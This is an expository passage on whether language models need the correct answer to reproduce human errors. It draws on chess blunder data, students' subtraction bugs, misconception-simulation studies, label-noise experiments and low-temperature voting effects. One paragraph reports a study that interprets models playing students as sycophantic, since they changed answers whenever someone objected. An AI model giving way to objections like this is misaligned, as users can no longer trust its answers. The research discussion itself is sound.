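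Errors in simple multiplication have an equally clear structure. When Jamie Campbell and David Graham tested adults in 1985, about 8% of the answers were wrong. Roughly four-fifths of the wrong answers were correct for another problem that shared one of the numbers, such as 48 or 63 for 7 × 8. If people had picked wrong answers at random from the range of the table, only about 18% of their errors on 7 × 8 would have fit this pattern. Another common wrong answer to 7 × 8 is 54, which is 6 × 9, with each number off by one. A predictor that has the multiplication table could therefore put most of the probability it gives to wrong answers on a short list of nearby products.

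The rates of slips are regular enough that engineers use them to estimate the risk of accidents. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that people misread a label and choose the wrong switch about 3 times in 1,000, and make an error in simple arithmetic about 3 times in 100 even if they check their work. Vivek Dhakal and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,000 volunteers typing and found that about 1.2% of characters were still wrong when people finished a sentence, after they had corrected many more errors. The text a language model learns from normally contains only the errors that survive correction, so the rate it has to learn is lower than the rate at which people make errors. That rate also varies between, say, a chat message and a published book.

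If slips have regular forms, a model should be able to learn them from examples. Researchers who build grammar checkers need models that can do this because they have too few real errors to train on. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) trained models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. The training examples were about 9,000 Estonian, 19,000 German and 31,000 Ukrainian sentences that people had corrected. Errors in this kind of text come from gaps in a learner's knowledge as well as from slips.

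The researchers had the models add errors to a million clean sentences in each language, then trained correction models first on these sentences and then on human errors. This raised the correction scores by about 2 to 2.4 points out of 100 compared with training on human errors alone. When the added errors came from changing letters and words at random, or from a spelling program's suggestions, the gain was 0.6 to 1.5 points. The difference is indirect evidence that the models had learned something about what human errors are like.

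To see which errors the models had learned, Luhtaru and colleagues trained correctors on generated errors alone, using as many sentences as the human set contained. In Estonian, these correctors fixed spelling errors and wrong noun and verb forms about as well as a corrector trained on human errors. They fixed far fewer errors in word order and missing punctuation, which were also underrepresented in the generated text. The researchers also labelled 100 sentences from each generating model and judged 25–45% of the changes problematic. Many of these changes replaced a word with a synonym, which isn't an error, or changed the meaning of the sentence.

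The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add errors without further training. These models made fewer problematic changes than the Llama-based models, but the Llama-based models came closer to the human mix of error types. With an early prompt and a temperature of 0.1, GPT-3.5 left out some error types altogether. For the final version, the researchers named the missing types in the prompt, gave more examples and raised the temperature to 1. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment tests only whether the errors resemble human ones overall, not whether a model can predict which word a particular learner will get wrong.

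### Predicting when a person will blunder

Predicting when someone will make an error requires data on what people do in the same situation, including when they get it right. Chess provides plenty of such data. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces on the board, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They had 24.6 million decisions in these positions from amateur games on the internet and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each player had three minutes in total.

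Their main measure of difficulty is the fraction of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do much better, and a simple model in which they are c times more likely to choose any given safe move than any given blunder describes their results well. It gives

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β),

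with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half of the moves are blunders, the formula gives rates of about 6% and 1%. If nine-tenths are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

The position strongly affects how often players blunder. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the blunder rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when the blunder potential was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

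Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a set of amateur decisions in which exactly half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given the two players' ratings, 53% when given the time left on the clock, and 75% when given the features of the position. Adding ratings or time to the features of the position did not improve its accuracy. With blunder potential alone it reached 73%, though calculating blunder potential requires knowing which moves are correct.

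The three predictors roughly match the parts of an error described above. The position is the question, the rating partly describes the person, and the clock partly describes the occasion. However, a rating is a crude summary of a player, and it contributed more once the researchers held the position fixed. Across 25 common positions with more than 500 blunders each, predictions were 62% accurate on average using ratings, 54% using times, and 63% using both. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more than weaker ones, so a predictor can't assume that skill always helps.

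Under time pressure, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last ten seconds or so but was nearly flat before that. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do. Finished text rarely records such hesitation, so a language model has less information for predicting these blunders than someone watching the game.

Human chess players predicted blunders less accurately than the program did. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program on the same task.

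An accuracy of 75% also overstates how reliable the program's blunder predictions would be in ordinary play, where blunders are much less common than in the balanced set. That set contained about 300,000 blunders, drawn from 6.6 million decisions, so the original rate was about 4.5% if the researchers kept every blunder. At that rate, if the program is equally accurate on blunders and safe moves, only about 12% of its blunder predictions would be right, and players would still blunder about 1.5% of the time when it predicted a safe move. Blunders would therefore be about eight times as common when the program predicted one as when it predicted a safe move.

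Chess blunders include errors of judgement as well as slips, and a computer can measure exactly how difficult each position is. There are fewer clues to when a typist will next type "teh", because "the" is no harder to type in one sentence than in another. The rate and form of slips are therefore far easier to predict than when each one will happen.

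## Does reproducing an error require knowing the correct answer?

A predictor mostly does need to know the correct answer to reproduce slips, because they depart in varied ways from the string the writer meant to produce. Shared errors are harder to judge, since a predictor might repeat the same false sentence or follow the same faulty procedure as people do without ever knowing the correct answer.

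"Knowing" the correct answer can also mean several things. A predictor might work out the correct answer as a step toward predicting the wrong one. It might be able to work out the correct answer when predicting another text requires it, but not do so for this one. Or it might have only some of the facts and steps needed for the correct answer. An argument that a predictor must know the correct answer may establish only one of these.

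### Four routes to one wrong answer

In one well-known subtraction bug, a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 52 − 38, this pupil subtracts 2 from 8 and 3 from 5, and writes 26 instead of the correct answer, 14.

If "52 − 38 = 26" appeared often enough in the training text, a model could reproduce it from memory, as it might "we use only a tenth of our brains", without knowing the right answer or doing any subtraction. But remembering that string wouldn't help it predict a pupil's answer to 63 − 27. Recall works for errors that are often repeated in the same words, and pupils' errors in sums rarely are.

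To emulate the pupil's error on 52 − 38, the predictor applies the pupil's own rule, which gives 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2. This doesn't involve computing the correct answer, 14. The predictor needs single-digit subtraction, which is part of correct arithmetic, but not borrowing.

A compute-then-distort predictor starts from the correct answer, 14. For this bug, an exact rule covers two-digit problems with the larger number on top. If the correct method borrows, the predictor replaces the last digit of the correct answer, d, with 10 − d and adds 1 to the digit on its left. This turns 14 into 26. For 63 − 27, it turns 36 into 44, which the pupil would also write. This predictor and one that follows the pupil's procedure could therefore agree on all of these problems, even though only the first computes the correct answer.

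Such a predictor also has to find the distortion that people make. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models were given questions with their correct answers and asked to write wrong options. The models' options resembled one another but mostly differed from those that people had written. This is only indirect evidence about pupils' errors, because the human options came from question writers, but it suggests that a model with the right answer and a general sense of what looks plausible can miss the errors people would choose.

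The remaining route, weighing authors, applies when the predictor doesn't know who is writing. It then has to combine what each possible author would write:

P(answer) = sum over authors of P(author given the earlier text) × P(answer given the author).

To do this, the predictor needs a method, such as recall or emulation, for producing each possible author's answer. If some of those authors would be right, the answers it produces must include the correct one.

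| Route | How it reaches 26 | Does it need 14? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Retrieves a stored "52 − 38 = 26" | No |
| Emulation | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | No |
| Compute-then-distort | Finds 14 and changes both digits | Yes |
| Weighing authors | Combines what different pupils would write | Yes, if some pupils would write 14 |

### Working out which pupil is writing

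Suppose that 10% of pupils have the bug, and that for 52 − 38 they write 26 with probability 0.95 and the correct answer, 14, with probability 0.005. Suppose the other pupils write 14 with probability 0.95 and 26 with probability 0.005. Both groups write other answers the rest of the time. The best prediction for an unknown pupil is then about 86% for 14 and 10% for 26.

If the pupil writes 26, Bayes' rule gives

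P(bug given 26) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.0950 / 0.0995 ≈ 0.955.

One answer has raised the probability of the bug from 10% to about 95%, because a bug-holder is 190 times as likely as another pupil to write 26. For the next problem, 63 − 27, the probability of 44 is now

0.955 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.005 ≈ 0.91,

and the probability of the right answer, 36, has fallen to about 5%. Real pupils are less consistent than this, as bug migration shows, so a single answer would usually tell a predictor less.

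Some answers don't help the predictor distinguish the faulty rule from the correct one. For 58 − 31, both rules give 27, so the probability of the bug stays at 10%. A test for misconceptions has to avoid such problems. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 documented faulty rules in mathematics into programs that generate problems and pupils' wrong answers. For borrowing errors, the software chooses digits that make the pupil borrow in the intended column.

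How much the predictor needs each rule depends on what it has already seen of the pupil's work. Suppose the pupil is unknown and the problem is 52 − 38. A predictor that has only the correct rule, and gives 14 a probability of 0.95 and 26 a probability of 0.005, has an average loss 0.30 bits above the floor. A predictor that has only the faulty rule gives 26 its proper probability but has to spread the rest equally over 50 other answers, so its average loss is about 4.6 bits above the floor. Once the pupil has written 26, the average loss for 63 − 27 is about 6.6 bits above the floor with only the correct rule and about 0.2 bits above it with only the faulty rule.

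That last figure assumes that the predictor has correctly inferred who has the bug, which is difficult without the correct rule. Suppose a predictor has only the faulty rule and models other pupils as choosing at random among about 50 answers. When a pupil writes 27 for 58 − 31, the answer matches the faulty rule, so the predictor raises the probability of the bug to about 84%, although nearly all competent pupils would also write 27. The predictor could avoid this mistake by checking whether any column has the larger digit at the bottom, because the two rules disagree only in that case. This check doesn't require working out the right answer, but predicting what the other pupils will write still requires the correct rule.

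With more than two possible rules, the inference becomes much harder. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) uses school mathematics questions whose wrong options teachers had labelled with 2,587 misconceptions. In one example, a pupil is asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, and answers 17. The pupil may believe the range is the largest number in the list.

Ross and Andreas asked models to describe the misconception behind a wrong answer, then ranked all the labelled misconceptions by their similarity to the description. A model scored 1 if the true misconception came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, with 0 below 25th place. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.271, close to the 1/4 it would get if the true misconception always came fourth. The low score may partly reflect how the ranking compared descriptions, but it is also true that a single wrong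 answer often fits several misconceptions.

### Why the truth may help with shared errors

The best argument for a general "yes" is that the same model must predict other pupils' answers, the answer key and the teacher's corrections as well as the answers of pupils who use a faulty procedure. Correct arithmetic helps predict most of this text, so a capable model will probably learn it whether or not it helps predict errors. The model may then need less capacity to store the faulty procedure as a small change to the correct one than to store it separately.

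The chance that someone makes an error also depends on how hard the correct solution is. Even a predictor that has the popular wrong answer needs to estimate how many people will give it. Anderson and colleagues, whose chess data showed how strongly blunders depend on the position, also looked at positions with exactly one safe move. The blunder rate rose with the number of legal moves, even though the safe move is sometimes obvious, for example when there is only one way to recapture a piece. Counting the legal moves requires only the rules of chess, but finding out that just one of them is safe requires analysing the position.

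However, this argument shows only that the predictor needs to estimate how difficult a problem is. It can often do this from surface clues, such as a zero in the top number of a subtraction problem. Such clues work less well in chess, where moving one piece by a square can change which moves are safe.

Faulty procedures also contain many correct steps. In an example from *MalruleLib*, a pupil borrows without reducing the column to the left and writes 408 − 384 = 124, when the right answer is 24. The pupil's last two digits are correct, and so is each single-digit subtraction. To emulate this pupil, a model needs much of the skill behind the correct answer, including how to borrow, but it can produce 124 without ever producing 24.

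Some language models start from the full solution when they reason in writing. For *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (2026), Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to write three wrong options for each of 429 school mathematics questions. They analysed 240 samples of the models' written reasoning and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 worked through a complete solution before proposing wrong answers in 92.5% of its samples, and GLM-4.7 in 97.8%. In roughly three-quarters of these cases, the model then introduced an error at a particular step. In one sample, a model simplified (6 + 9m)/3 to 2 + 3m, then got 2 + 9m by dividing only the 6.

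Including the right answer in the prompt also seemed to help, raising the average share of the question writers' wrong options that DeepSeek-V3.2 found from 0.52 to 0.56. Without written reasoning, the share was 0.34, and the model's supposedly wrong options included the right answer 0.39 times per question on average, compared with 0.02 times with reasoning. One reason to solve the problem first is therefore to avoid offering the right answer by accident. This reason doesn't apply to a model predicting a pupil's answer, because pupils sometimes answer correctly. The experiment shows that solving a problem and then distorting the solution is a workable way to write wrong options, but it doesn't show that predicting pupils' answers requires this method.

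### When later text exposes the error

Text often continues after an error, and the model also has to predict what follows, which may depend on the correct answer. A teacher may correct the sum, a program may fail a test, or a pupil may take a measurement that doesn't match their prediction.

Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gives the example of a short Python program that creates an empty list, then checks whether the list contains anything and whether its first item is 1. A beginner who thinks Python always checks both conditions expects an error message, since an empty list has no first item. Python actually stops as soon as the first condition fails, and the program prints "safe". Suppose the beginner writes on a forum that the program should crash, then pastes in the output. A next-token predictor could use the misconception to predict the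 first part of the post, but it would need the correct rule to predict the output.

How much a predictor gains from learning the correct rule depends on how often corrections appear in the text. Suppose one wrong answer in ten is followed by a correction that states the right answer. A predictor that assigns equal probability to 50 candidate answers loses log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, on each correction. That averages 0.56 bits per wrong answer, and learning the correct rule would save nearly all of it. If errors are never corrected, learning the rule doesn't provide this saving.

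Even when corrections are common, the model needs the right answer only by the time it reaches the correction. It could work out 26 when predicting the pupil's answer and 14 when predicting the teacher's. But almost all large language models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each token can use intermediate results from earlier tokens. Training can therefore reward a model for computing the right answer early, possibly while it is still predicting the wrong one. Later corrections thus give a strong reason to expect the right answer to be available somewhere in a model that learns from corrected errors, but a weaker reason to expect the model to use it in producing the error.

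### When the false answer comes more easily

Reproducing an error may not always require knowing the correct answer. The training loss depends on the model's predictions, not on how it computes them, so it doesn't reward finding the correct answer first. If the false answer is easier to compute, emulating the process that produced the error is likely to take less computation.

Many human errors are shortcuts. The pupil who thinks the range is the largest number only has to find 17, while the correct answer requires subtracting −10 from 17 to get 27. In another example from *MalruleLib*, someone walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, and a pupil gives the straight-line distance from the start as 8 + 3 = 11. The correct answer is √73, or about 8.54, but predicting 11 doesn't require computing a square root.

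The subtraction bug is also a shortcut, especially for a model that writes numbers one digit at a time from the left. With the faulty rule, the model can calculate the first digit of 52 − 38 as 5 − 3, whereas the correct rule requires it to check first whether the next column needs to borrow.

In other cases, the false answer is more common in the text than the true one. A model with limited capacity may then store a popular myth but not the obscure fact that contradicts it, because that fact appears too rarely for the model to learn. Such a model will reproduce the myth without having the correct answer stored anywhere. This is most likely for misconceptions that few people write about critically.

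In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to make an error and stop giving correct answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve simple equations correctly, using 2,000 examples of each type. They then trained copies of it on pupils' errors. One misconception was to add the number in front of a bracket instead of multiplying by it. After 800 examples, the model reproduced the error about 90% of the time. After 3,200, it correctly solved only 0.2% of the equations where the misconception applied.

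A model can therefore produce an error reliably while almost never producing the correct answer. But when the researchers added about 100 correct examples to the training data, the model's accuracy across all types of equation rose from 23% to 87%. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had kept much of its original ability to find the correct answer.

Some errors were also much easier to learn than others. With 100 examples, the model reached about 95% accuracy on a misconception in which pupils skip the final division, going from Ax = B straight to x = B. With 3,200 examples, it reached only 9% on one in which pupils multiply by the same number twice, turning A(B × C) into A × B × A × C. That the model learned the skipped step more easily than the added one fits the idea that simple errors favour emulation. But simplicity can't explain everything, since replacing multiplication with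 addition also looks easy and took 800 examples.

A model can know the correct answer and still fail to predict a pupil's error. Ross and Andreas told models which misconception a pupil had and asked them to choose that pupil's answer from four options. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions correctly but chose the pupil's answer only 66.3% of the time.

A model does not need the correct answer every time it reproduces an error, because it can recall the error or emulate the process that produced it. The weaker claim that a capable model will have learned the answer overall is more plausible, at least for errors that other writers often avoid or correct. Knowing the answer lowers the loss on those writers' text, even if it does not help predict the error itself.

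### Telling the routes apart from behaviour

Changing a problem's numbers or wording shows whether a predictor has learned more than a stored string. Chen and colleagues showed nine language models one of a simulated pupil's wrong answers and asked them to predict the pupil's answer to another problem. On average, the models predicted correctly 56.1% of the time when the new problem had the same form, but only 40.5% when it had a different form, such as a story about walking instead of a formula. Some of their success on problems of the same form probably came from copying a local pattern without identifying the pupil's rule.

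Problems that a model can't solve help separate emulation from compute-then-distort. A predictor that must first find the correct answer should miss the pupil's error whenever it can't solve the problem. In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 65.0% of the problems and predicted 77.1% of the pupils' wrong answers to problems of the same form. If both sets of problems were equally hard, then in at least 12% of cases the model predicted the error without being able to solve the problem. But 65% is a surprisingly low score on school mathematics for this model, so ambiguous questions or strict marking may explain some of the difference. Checking each problem separately would give better evidence than comparing averages.

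We could also test the predictor by telling it falsely that 52 − 38 is 24, then asking what the pupil with the bug would write. Emulation would still give 26, because the pupil's rule uses only the original digits. Compute-then-distort would turn 24 into 36 if it started from the stated answer. But it would also give 26 if the predictor ignored that answer and solved the problem itself, so only a shift towards 36 would be informative.

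The question format can also make it unclear how a model reached a wrong answer. Yeltekin told 13 models to answer as if they had a particular programming misconception, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the misconception's answer on 96.7% of 60 questions. Half of these questions were true-or-false, so a model could score well on them by finding the correct answer and picking the other one, without emulating a beginner.

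The order of the steps in a model's written reasoning can suggest whether it used the correct answer to reproduce an error. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to explain how a pupil had reached a given wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package contained 10 spoons, but the pupil answered 4. The model first found the correct answer, 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification to get 4. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A pupil could have reached 4 more naturally by subtracting 5 and 3 from 12.

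The researchers also gave models a flawed solution with its final answer removed and asked them to continue the pupil's logic. The solutions came from GPT-3.5 rather than from real pupils. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A much smaller Llama model, trained for this task, gave the expected wrong answer 70.2% of the time and the correct one only 4.6%. When the larger model didn't give the expected wrong answer, it gave the correct one about 90% of the time, compared with about 15% for the smaller model. The larger model could clearly work out many of the correct answers, but this doesn't show that it used the correct answer in the cases where it gave the wrong one.

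A related test is how a simulated pupil responds to feedback, since a pupil with a faulty rule should mainly change an answer when the feedback addresses that rule. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that models playing pupils changed their answers about equally often whether the feedback addressed the right misconception, addressed a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. The models may have had the correct answer all along, or they may have given way whenever someone objected, which is how the paper interprets the result.

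Most of these tests used models that developers had post-trained to give correct answers, so a return to correct answers may reflect post-training more than how a base model predicts errors. A more direct test would give a base model a page of one pupil's sums and measure the probabilities of 44 and 36 as the answer to 63 − 27. Including 58 − 31 = 27 earlier on the page should barely change these probabilities, while including 52 − 38 = 26 should make 44 much more likely.

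The test could then move to longer numbers that require borrowing across several columns. For 50,002 − 17,348, the correct answer is 32,654, and the pupil's rule gives 47,346. A predictor using emulation can still treat each column separately, so it should lose little accuracy. A predictor using compute-then-distort has to do all the borrowing first, so it should mispredict the pupil's answer when it gets the subtraction wrong.

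## What do networks learn from training data that contain errors?

Researchers can compare kinds of error directly by adding errors to the training data. They then know which answers are wrong, how often each wrong answer appears and whether a model could predict it. Nobody knows these things for ordinary web text.

### Random wrong labels

Much of the early work used image classifiers, networks that pick a label for a picture. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled picture, they added 100 copies with random labels. About a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so each set of 101 labels contains about 11 correct ones and 10 of each wrong digit. Their best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection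 of small photographs, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

This is possible because the test counts only the network's top choice. A network that matched the label frequencies perfectly would give the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%, so its top choice would always be correct.

Learning such a small difference takes a lot of data. With ten random labels for every correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled pictures to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000.

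Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. They used 20 wrong or random labels for every correct one and gradually made one wrong digit more common than the others. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the correct one. Favouring a digit that networks easily confuse with the correct one made little difference.

There is a simple formula for how many evenly spread errors a network can tolerate. Suppose there are K possible labels and someone changes a fraction η of them to a different label chosen at random. The correct label then has a frequency of 1 − η, and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The correct label is the most common one as long as

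η < (K − 1)/K,

which is 90% for ten labels and 50% for two. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this limit certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

Next-token predictors can also tolerate random errors. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers on strings of bits followed by their parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), with the intermediate steps included in some examples. Many of its findings about how models learn this task still held when 10% or 20% of the final answers were flipped.

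### How temperature affects independent and shared errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied similar reasoning to models that imitate people. By "transcendence" they mean that a model outperforms every one of the people who produced its training data, whom they call experts. In their simplest case, a single expert produces all the data and sometimes answers at random:

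f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ)f*(y|x).

Here x is the question, y is an answer, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and f* is an ideal expert who always gives a best answer. With probability ρ, the noisy expert picks any of the |Y| answers at random, and otherwise answers as the ideal expert would.

Suppose an expert faces 20 possible answers, only one of them correct, and picks one uniformly at random with probability ρ = 0.6, otherwise giving the correct answer. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43, and each of the 19 wrong answers has 0.03. A model that minimises log-loss learns these same probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it is right 43% of the time, like the expert. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its accuracy to 92%, and accuracy approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. This limit holds for any ρ below 1, because the correct answer is always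 more likely than each wrong one by 1 − ρ.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on several experts who all answer the same questions equally often can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its performance is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the experts, and the model then beats the best expert if the most popular answers score better than that expert's.

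A model can learn the right answer even when most of the experts it trains on are guessing. Suppose five experts each know a different one of five subjects and guess among 20 answers in the other four. Each expert is right 24% of the time overall. On each question, the correct answer makes up 24% of the responses and each wrong answer only 4%. A model trained on these responses and sampled at a temperature near 0 picks the most common answer, so it gets every question right.

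When most writers share an error, lowering the temperature removes the correct answer instead, as in the earlier example where 80% of writers give the same wrong answer.

| What the writers produce | Correct at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% correct, the rest spread evenly over 19 wrong answers | 43% | 92% | 100% |
| 20% correct, 80% give the same wrong answer | 20% | 6% | 0% |
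| 30% correct, 35% give the same wrong answer, 35% spread evenly over 35 others | 30% | 42% | 0% |

As the last row shows, a shared error can become the most likely output at low temperatures without being in the majority, because it only has to be more common than the correct answer. As the temperature falls, accuracy first rises because the scattered errors become rarer, then drops to zero as the shared error displaces the correct answer. An experiment that compared only temperatures of 1 and 0.5 would wrongly suggest that lower temperatures help.

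Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between players rated at most 1000 or at most 1300. At a temperature near 0, these models reached a rating of around 1500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because their play was less varied.

### Combining people who each know a little

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote on written facts. They took facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the model couldn't already have learned the answers. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of the facts. For each remaining fact, the expert had a false version with a wrong name of the same type, such as one country in place of another.

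The experts wrote short paragraphs of simple sentences, each stating one fact. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 10 million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete each fact. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the correct answer, while the other 80 hold false versions scattered over many names. The vote needs enough experts for this difference to show. If there are only a few, it's possible that no two will agree.

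In this experiment, an expert who has a fact wrong gets it wrong every time. These errors still cancel out in the vote, as random slips would, because the other experts don't share them and the test question gives no clue about who is writing. Whether errors cancel therefore depends on whether other people share them, not on whether one person repeats them.

Abreu and colleagues recognise that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model might still learn the truth if people write more about what they know, a condition they call "skill selection". To simulate this, they divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert an accuracy, s, for each group. When a fact came up, the expert wrote it down with probability

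p = αs + (1 − α).

If α is 0, experts write down every fact, whether or not they know the subject. If α is 1, they write down a fact only as often as they are likely to be right about it.

For example, suppose 10 people out of 100 know the truth about something (s = 1) and the other 90 share one misconception (s = 0). With α at 0.8, the 90 write down the misconception a fifth of the time, which gives 18 false statements for every 10 true ones. With α at 0.95, there are only 4.5 false statements for every 10 true ones, so 69% of the statements are correct even though only 10% of the people know the truth. True and false statements are equally common when α is about 0.89.

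Skill selection can help even at a temperature of 1, because the text is more accurate than the average person. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both at this temperature only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the expert's share of the text about that question, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the expert who does better on a question must also write more about it, on average.

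In the experiments, experts knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and α ranged from 0.8 to 1. The model's accuracy rose with α and came close to 100% when there were enough experts. However, by the paper's description, the program still chose each expert's false facts separately, so two experts who were wrong about the same fact would often have had different wrong answers. The experiments show that specialisation helps, but they don't directly test what happens when most people share a misconception.

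For popular myths, real writing may not satisfy the condition. Doctors probably write more about medicine than other people do, but someone who thinks we use only a tenth of our brains has more reason to mention it than someone who has never heard the claim or finds it silly. Corrections help if enough people write them.

### Each problem solved once right and once wrong

The experiments above mostly vary how common each answer is. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training favours the correct answer when right and wrong solutions are equally common. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from its first version.

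Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on each of two versions of the main training data. Both versions contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random. For instance, the wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

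To measure what the models had learned, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have generated for each problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions).

A model that copies the frequencies in the training data scores 50% no matter how many wrong solutions are possible, and so would an ideal next-token predictor.

| Parameters | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one false rule | Pair accuracy, random errors |
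|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

A model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the wrong solutions had random errors, but only 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. On a separate set of problems, each with either a right or a wrong solution, the figures were 59.4% and 50.1%.

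The smaller models' low shares don't show a preference for wrong answers, because small models spread some probability over strings that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with only correct solutions, the smallest still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers, while the largest gave them almost none. The shares for the false rule were just below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

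The advantage over random errors is small in log-loss. If a model gave the correct solution 59% probability on every problem when the true frequency was 50%, its loss would be only about 0.02 bits per problem above the floor. Training therefore puts very little pressure on a model to remove this extra loss. The measure also ignores any wrong solution that the program couldn't have generated. A model that gave some probability to such solutions could score above 50% without really favouring the correct one.

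The advantage persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With two random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would score 33.3%, but the 86-million-parameter model scored 44.9%. With four, copying would give 20%, but the model scored 36.1%. Frequency mattered much more when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

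The type of error made a larger difference when the models wrote solutions at a temperature near 0. The largest model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. The voting argument predicts this difference. Random errors spread their probability over many solutions, so the correct one remains the most likely, while a consistent false rule produces a single false solution that is about as likely as the correct one.

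Krestnikov also tried 20,000 paragraphs of real text from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, a program made the same substitutions throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models of all four sizes preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Studies of contradictory training data usually compare the correct solution with one wrong solution. Pair accuracy is the fraction of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher average log-probability per token than the wrong one. Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong solutions. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution should score higher in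 every comparison, even though the wrong ones together are equally probable.

The 86-million-parameter model's pair accuracy of 87.4% is 37 points above chance, but its share of 59.0% is only 9 points above. The 3.5-million-parameter model has a pair accuracy of 71.7% but a share far below 50%, so whether it shows a preference at all depends on the measure used. When only one wrong solution is possible, splitting can't inflate pair accuracy, so the comparisons for consistent false rules are more trustworthy.

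This problem undermined the preprint's original argument that models favour correct answers because a correct system takes less information to describe than a messy false one. One experiment had used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov first took as evidence for the argument. But the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong solutions.

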